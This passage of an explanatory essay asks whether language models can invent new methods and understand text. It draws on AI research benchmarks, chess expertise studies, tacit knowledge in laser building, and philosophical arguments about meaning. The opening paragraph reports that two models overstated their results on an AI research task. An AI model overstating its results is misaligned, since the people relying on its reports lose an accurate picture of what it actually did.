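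In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models hadn't read about. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent one.

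Lack of feedback doesn't quite explain this failure, because the models could measure their progress by running experiments to see whether a training method worked. But each experiment takes far more time and money than checking a proof. When a researcher can run only a few dozen experiments, choosing them well matters more than persistence. METR's finding that seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms hadn't clearly sped up also suggests this.

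*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes experiments in which a model has to discover rules by choosing its own tests. The designers, Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha, built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five laws quite unlike those on Earth. One AI agent made some initial observations. Others then proposed hypotheses, picked the most useful one to test and ran the experiment with simulated instruments, repeating this for up to 24 hours.

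ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, however, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of those laws were not found by any model.

ARIA's scoring was generous because it counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise false laws, so a model could gain from extra guesses. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world on each run would be scored as solving it about 70 per cent of the time. ARIA also reports no human results for comparison. Even so, GPT-5.5's performance in chemistry is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only derive what they have already seen, because the designers made up the laws and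 kept them private. GPT-5.5 also scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so that score can't have measured a general inability to learn new rules.

The ARC Prize Foundation is planning a test, ARC-AGI-4, of an ability that models still lack. Faisal reports that the test is due in early 2027 and will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

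### Experts store patterns too

The objection assumes that deep reasoning in people is something other than a large store of familiar cases. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it strange that models reason well only where they have knowledge, because "Human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge." Research on chess experts gives a reason to doubt that claim about people.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon repeated the test with the pieces scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had seen so many games that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group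 as one item, but his memory in general wasn't unusually good. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns.

On this account, much of an expert's apparent depth is recognition. A chess master sees at once which few moves are worth considering and analyses only those. An experienced doctor may suspect the right disease within seconds. If people get their depth partly from stored patterns, a model's use of them doesn't prove that its reasoning is shallow. Breadth would also be an advantage, because patterns from one field sometimes fit another. The unit distance proof worked because the model matched towers of number systems, familiar from elsewhere, to a problem about dots on a sheet.

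The chess studies aren't enough to support the whole argument. The original experiment compared only three players, and later work with many more found that masters keep a small advantage on random positions. Remembering a board is also different from choosing a move. Masters calculate, which can lead them to reject a move that seemed right at first. Badanin's models, each trained on the games of one top player, had plenty of opportunity to learn that player's patterns, but without search this didn't make them play better. Recognition narrows the options, but a player or model still has to check them. Today's reasoning models can do both, at least where a check is available.

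People also acquire their patterns from far fewer examples. Someone who studied ten games a day for 20 years would see about 73,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself while learning chess, though it ended up far stronger than any master. Chollet designed his definition to capture this difference, which remains even if the expert and the machine end up relying on the same kind of knowledge.

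## What does text leave out, and does a model understand what it has read?

A chess master who sees at once that a position is strong may not be able to explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The written record doesn't contain what people can't put into words, so a model can't simply read it there.

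Polanyi used cycling to show that someone can write down how a skill works without passing the skill on. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side they are falling to, and the curve holds the bicycle up. In a steady turn, the cyclist balances when

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

Here r is the radius of the turn, v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist who leans 10 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a turn with a radius of about 14.5 metres. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and memorising it wouldn't help a beginner stay upright.

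### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It was difficult to send an even electrical discharge through the gas before the discharge collapsed into an arc. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

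The sociologist Harry Collins describes in *The TEA Set* (1974) how the technique for building TEA lasers spread to Britain. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

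Competition explains some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also left out details they didn't know were important. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant. For another design, the inventors supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, a third used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

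Two people also told Collins that they had failed to learn the technique from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model that has read every paper on the subject is in much the same position. But unlike that person, it has also read thousands of accounts of how people repaired other electrical equipment, and might think to check the transformer. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit, as it did when Collins published the story of the transformer.

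Some gaps last a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

Models also have a kind of tacit knowledge, which they get from text. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he wrote in 2012 and never published. It correctly named him as the author but couldn't point to anything specific that identified him. Lee argues that models acquire this knowledge almost entirely during training, whereas scientists keep forming hunches as they work. A model that helped build a laser could keep notes on every failed discharge, but they would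 contain only what it could put into words.

### What else people don't write down

People rarely publish experiments that fail. Suppose 20 laboratories test a worthless treatment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. On average, one will seem to find that the treatment works. If only that laboratory publishes, the written record contains one success and no failures. Collins heard of a British group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up. Other builders would have found that useful to know, but people don't usually publish that kind of result.

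A reader can partly infer that failures are missing. Statisticians suspect that results are missing when small studies of a treatment report much larger effects than big ones, because small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to abandon. A model could apply the same check across a whole field, which would reveal that some results are missing, but not what each laboratory tried or why it failed.

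Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted. They mention that a sheep is black but rarely that one is white, so a model that only counted which words occur together might infer that most sheep are black. Even algebra depends on unstated rules. Collins notes that pupils must know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint pen, and on any day of the week, though teachers don't teach it.

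Models seem to fill this gap fairly well. Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. He offers the answer to illustrate how well models reason about everyday situations, not as experimental evidence. Probably nobody had written about that exact situation, but plenty of writing involves things that roll, slide or fall.

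What people leave unsaid is easier to infer when it affects a lot of what they do say. The colour of sheep affects descriptions of wool, snow and clouds, so learning it can improve many of a model's predictions. By contrast, almost nothing in print in 1971 reflected the importance of the transformer. A model's knowledge should therefore be best for common sense, which affects nearly every text, and worst for manual tricks that only a few people use.

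Text also leaves out most of what people see, hear and feel. Rothschild estimates that 30 seconds of low-quality video takes up about as much storage as *War and Peace*. He thinks this makes language a good medium for reasoning, because writers keep the details people care about and discard the rest. But some of the discarded detail matters, which is why it is hard to learn from a book when a pear is ripe.

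### What models learn about the senses from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested how much of the perceptual world a model can recover from language. They asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensory experiences are, and the models' ratings correlated with people's in all six kinds of perception. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the ratings for colours. Colours form a circle because people see red and violet as similar, even though their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The ratings for musical notes formed a spiral, because notes an octave apart sound alike to people.

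These results show that text contains much about how experiences relate to one another. The models may have learned these relationships from explicit descriptions rather than working them out, since many books describe the colour wheel. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so the older models are better evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked inside seven text-based models for a map of the night sky. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the model's internal state at the end of each. They reduced each state to the eight numbers that captured the most variation between the sentences.

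If the models arrange these objects as they appear in the sky, a simple formula should convert the eight numbers into a position. The researchers fitted the formula to 187 objects, used it to predict where the remaining one was, and repeated this for every object. In six of the seven models, the median error at the best layer was between 12 and 21 degrees. The typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions often missed by roughly that distance. A random guess would land within 12 to 21 degrees of the object only about 1 to 3 per cent of the time.

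The arrangement was also spherical. On a flat chart of the sky, two neighbouring stars can end up at opposite edges, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of such an edge in the models. Their test left each object out of the formula but not out of the model's training text, so it can't show that a model inferred the position of a star it hadn't read about. The researchers leave open whether the models had memorised the positions. The models may also make little use of the map when they answer. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, showed only a weak map, but it placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates.

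Models do less well on sensation and movement. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), when text-only models rate the properties of words, they agree with people most closely on properties unrelated to the senses or the body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes similar difficulties, but also cites a study in which further training on some human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. Some of the gap may therefore be due to what people happen to write down. For example, people don't normally record how strongly they associate the word "gravel" with their feet, but they can if a researcher asks.

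### The octopus argument

A model might reproduce all these relationships and still not know what any of its words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean the marks or sounds of language. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I

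Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things speakers intend to communicate, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with the intention behind it. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. A system that has only encountered expressions has no access to the intentions paired with them.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It can manage small talk about sunsets, and when the islander describes a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea!" But then a bear chases the islander, who asks what to do with a stick. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it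 can't give useful advice.

Bender's lecture slides, in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, use GPT-2's output as the octopus's reply: "You're not going to get away with this!" A leading model today would give sensible advice about bears. This weakens the argument's prediction but doesn't refute its principle, since the model has read advice about bears and the octopus hadn't. The octopus's lack of information about bears also makes its failure poor evidence about meaning. A person who knew nothing about bears would give bad advice too, even if they understood every other word in the message.

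The slides also describe a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown the output of any program. It would be unfair to ask this model what a program does when it runs, and Bender and Koller say the model lacks meaning. Real code contains more clues than this suggests, because programmers write tests that pair a function's inputs with the result they expect. A model can predict those tests better if it learns what the function does, and nobody has to explain to it what a test is for. Learning from tests wouldn't connect the code to an actual computer, but it could teach the model to work out a program's result.

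One reply to the octopus argument is that the structure of text reflects the structure of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews research in which a mapping between a language model's internal representations and a vision model's can retrieve the right visual concept from text alone. Similarly, someone with a table of the distances between a hundred unnamed towns could draw an accurate map, then identify the towns by finding the one way the map fits an atlas.

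The person with the distances still needs the atlas, though, and the octopus has no equivalent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is strongest if we assume that only causal contact with the world, or information from it, can give words their content. Someone who thinks matching structure can also give words content has less reason to accept the argument.

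### People also know things second-hand

Another reply is that people regularly talk about things they have never encountered. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though everything he believes about Peano fits Gödel instead. He refers to Peano because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name wouldn't refer to anyone.

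Many people also can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts to draw the distinction. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way. People used the words in its training text to talk about real things, so the text is more than bare forms. Whether the model's words inherit this connection depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, a question they leave open.

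*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as other speakers do. The dispute is then about whether a model can have such an intention, and testing what it knows about Peano can't settle that.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something requires little understanding of it. Luke can refer to Peano and still understand almost nothing about him. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models' representations are connected to the world, especially after training on human feedback, but that this connection is unlikely to be enough for understanding.

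Research on blindness gives a better idea of how much understanding can come second-hand. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, and made similar inferences about unfamiliar objects. Both expected two examples of the same natural kind to match in colour more often than two cars would. So people can understand how colour works without seeing it, even when they don't know the colours of some objects. But the blind adults had other senses and a lifetime of conversation, which a model trained on text lacks.

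### Libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) argue that it is a mistake to ask what a model understands, as though it were a mind. They compare models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and someone can act on it without knowing the details. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on letters that thousands of other people wrote.

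On this view, the wider knowledge belongs to the people who wrote the training text. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi describe a model as creating a social relation between its users and those writers, and point out that researchers can sometimes trace an answer to particular documents. People have long treated markets and states as if they had minds, and Farrell and Shalizi think people are now making the same mistake about models.

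The comparison explains a lot about where models' abilities come from, including their dependence on human ratings and prompts as well as text. But Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations. The 2026 proofs are hard to fit with that expectation, though they may be partly due to reinforcement learning.

Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human". The facts behind such a pattern would belong to the writers, but none of them would have known about it. The researchers whose papers Swanson combined hadn't understood how their findings fitted together, and it would be strange to say that this understanding was theirs all along.

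### What a library lacks

Philosophers who study understanding usually separate it from knowing many facts. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that it requires grasping how the pieces of a body of information explain and support one another. Stephen Grimm emphasises the ability to anticipate how a change in one thing would affect another. The ideal gas law gives a simple case:

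P = nRT / V

The pressure of a gas depends on the amount of gas, its temperature and its volume. Someone might memorise a gas's pressure at a hundred volumes without noticing how pressure and volume are related. A person who understands the relationship can work out that halving the volume doubles the pressure if the temperature stays the same, and can explain that the molecules then hit the walls more often.

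In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin adds that understanding can rest on ideas that are not strictly true. The gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but the law still shows how real gases behave under ordinary conditions. Elgin also expects someone who understands a subject to respond to evidence and be able to draw new conclusions from what they accept.

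By these standards, a library doesn't understand gases. It may contain the gas law and an excellent explanation of it, but if no book gives the pressure at a particular volume, a reader has to work it out. A market also fails these standards, although it can respond to a new situation. When a mine closes, the price of its metal rises and factories use less, even if nobody planned for the closure, but the market can't explain why the metal is scarce.

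A good model can calculate the new pressure, explain why it changed, and describe what would happen if the molecules attracted one another. This is close to what Kvanvig and Grimm describe, and neither libraries nor markets can do it. The network that learned to add by rotation shows that training can produce a method that follows how the answer depends on the inputs. But the network that predicted planetary orbits seems not to have learned how force depends on mass and distance, and GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme that it then failed to use. So it makes more sense to ask whether a model understands a particular subject than whether it understands in general.

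Farrell and colleagues would still object that models have no conception of truth and falsity, which they say is why models tend to make up facts. This objection is serious if understanding requires caring whether something is true as well as revising one's answers in light of new evidence. It is weaker as an argument that the understanding must belong to the people who wrote the training text. A physics student also learns the gas law from other people's books, but we say she understands it once she can use and explain it.

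### Can a group understand what none of its members does?

Suppose a hospital research group includes a chemist who knows that a drug blocks an enzyme, and a cardiologist who knows that losing this enzyme damages the heart. If they never share this, the group has both facts but may still give the drug to a heart patient. If the group's rules require them to consult each other, the group will reliably reject the drug and can explain why, even if neither could have reached that decision alone.

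If understanding means being able to explain a subject and handle new cases, the second group understands something about the drug. Because only two facts are involved, the cardiologist herself understands the whole danger as soon as the chemist tells her about the enzyme. But in a project with hundreds of specialists, there may be nobody who can follow every step. Philosophers disagree about whether such a group understands the result or its members only understand their own parts and trust one another.

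Taber (2013) reviews a later book in which Collins takes an even stronger view of what groups know, arguing that society itself holds some tacit knowledge and that its members' brains connect much as neurones connect within one brain. He doesn't extend this to machines. He says that collective tacit knowledge explains how people can act in ways that depend on interpreting a social situation, and that machines can't act in these ways.

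Like the hospital group, a model draws on the knowledge of many specialists, and it understands a danger that spans two fields only if it connects facts from both. The two-hop experiments suggest that a model often fails to make such connections unless it writes out its reasoning, much as the group fails to when its members don't talk to each other.

### A proof that nobody has followed

If a model proves a theorem and a computer checks the proof, people can know that the theorem is true before any of them understands why. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof included computer checks too long to do by hand. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the resulting controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding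 of a proof", more than doubt about whether the theorem was true.

The program that checks a proof confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by permitted rules, but it doesn't understand the proof either, because it can't identify the idea that made it work. The model that wrote the proof may be able to. A mathematician could test this by asking the model which steps would fail without a certain assumption, or whether the method also solves a related problem. A model that reliably answered such questions would have new understanding in the working sense, even if no person yet shared it.

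People can then gain that understanding by studying the proof, as mathematicians did when they simplified the unit distance proof and reused its technique. They could do this because they understood what each part of the proof was for, which they could not have learned from a certificate that the proof was correct.

Writing a proof doesn't change a model's parameters. When the session ends, the proof and any notes remain, but Lee argues that whatever the model couldn't put into words is lost. If nobody has read the proof by then, it is like an unread book in a library. A person or a later run of the model can understand it only by working through the argument.
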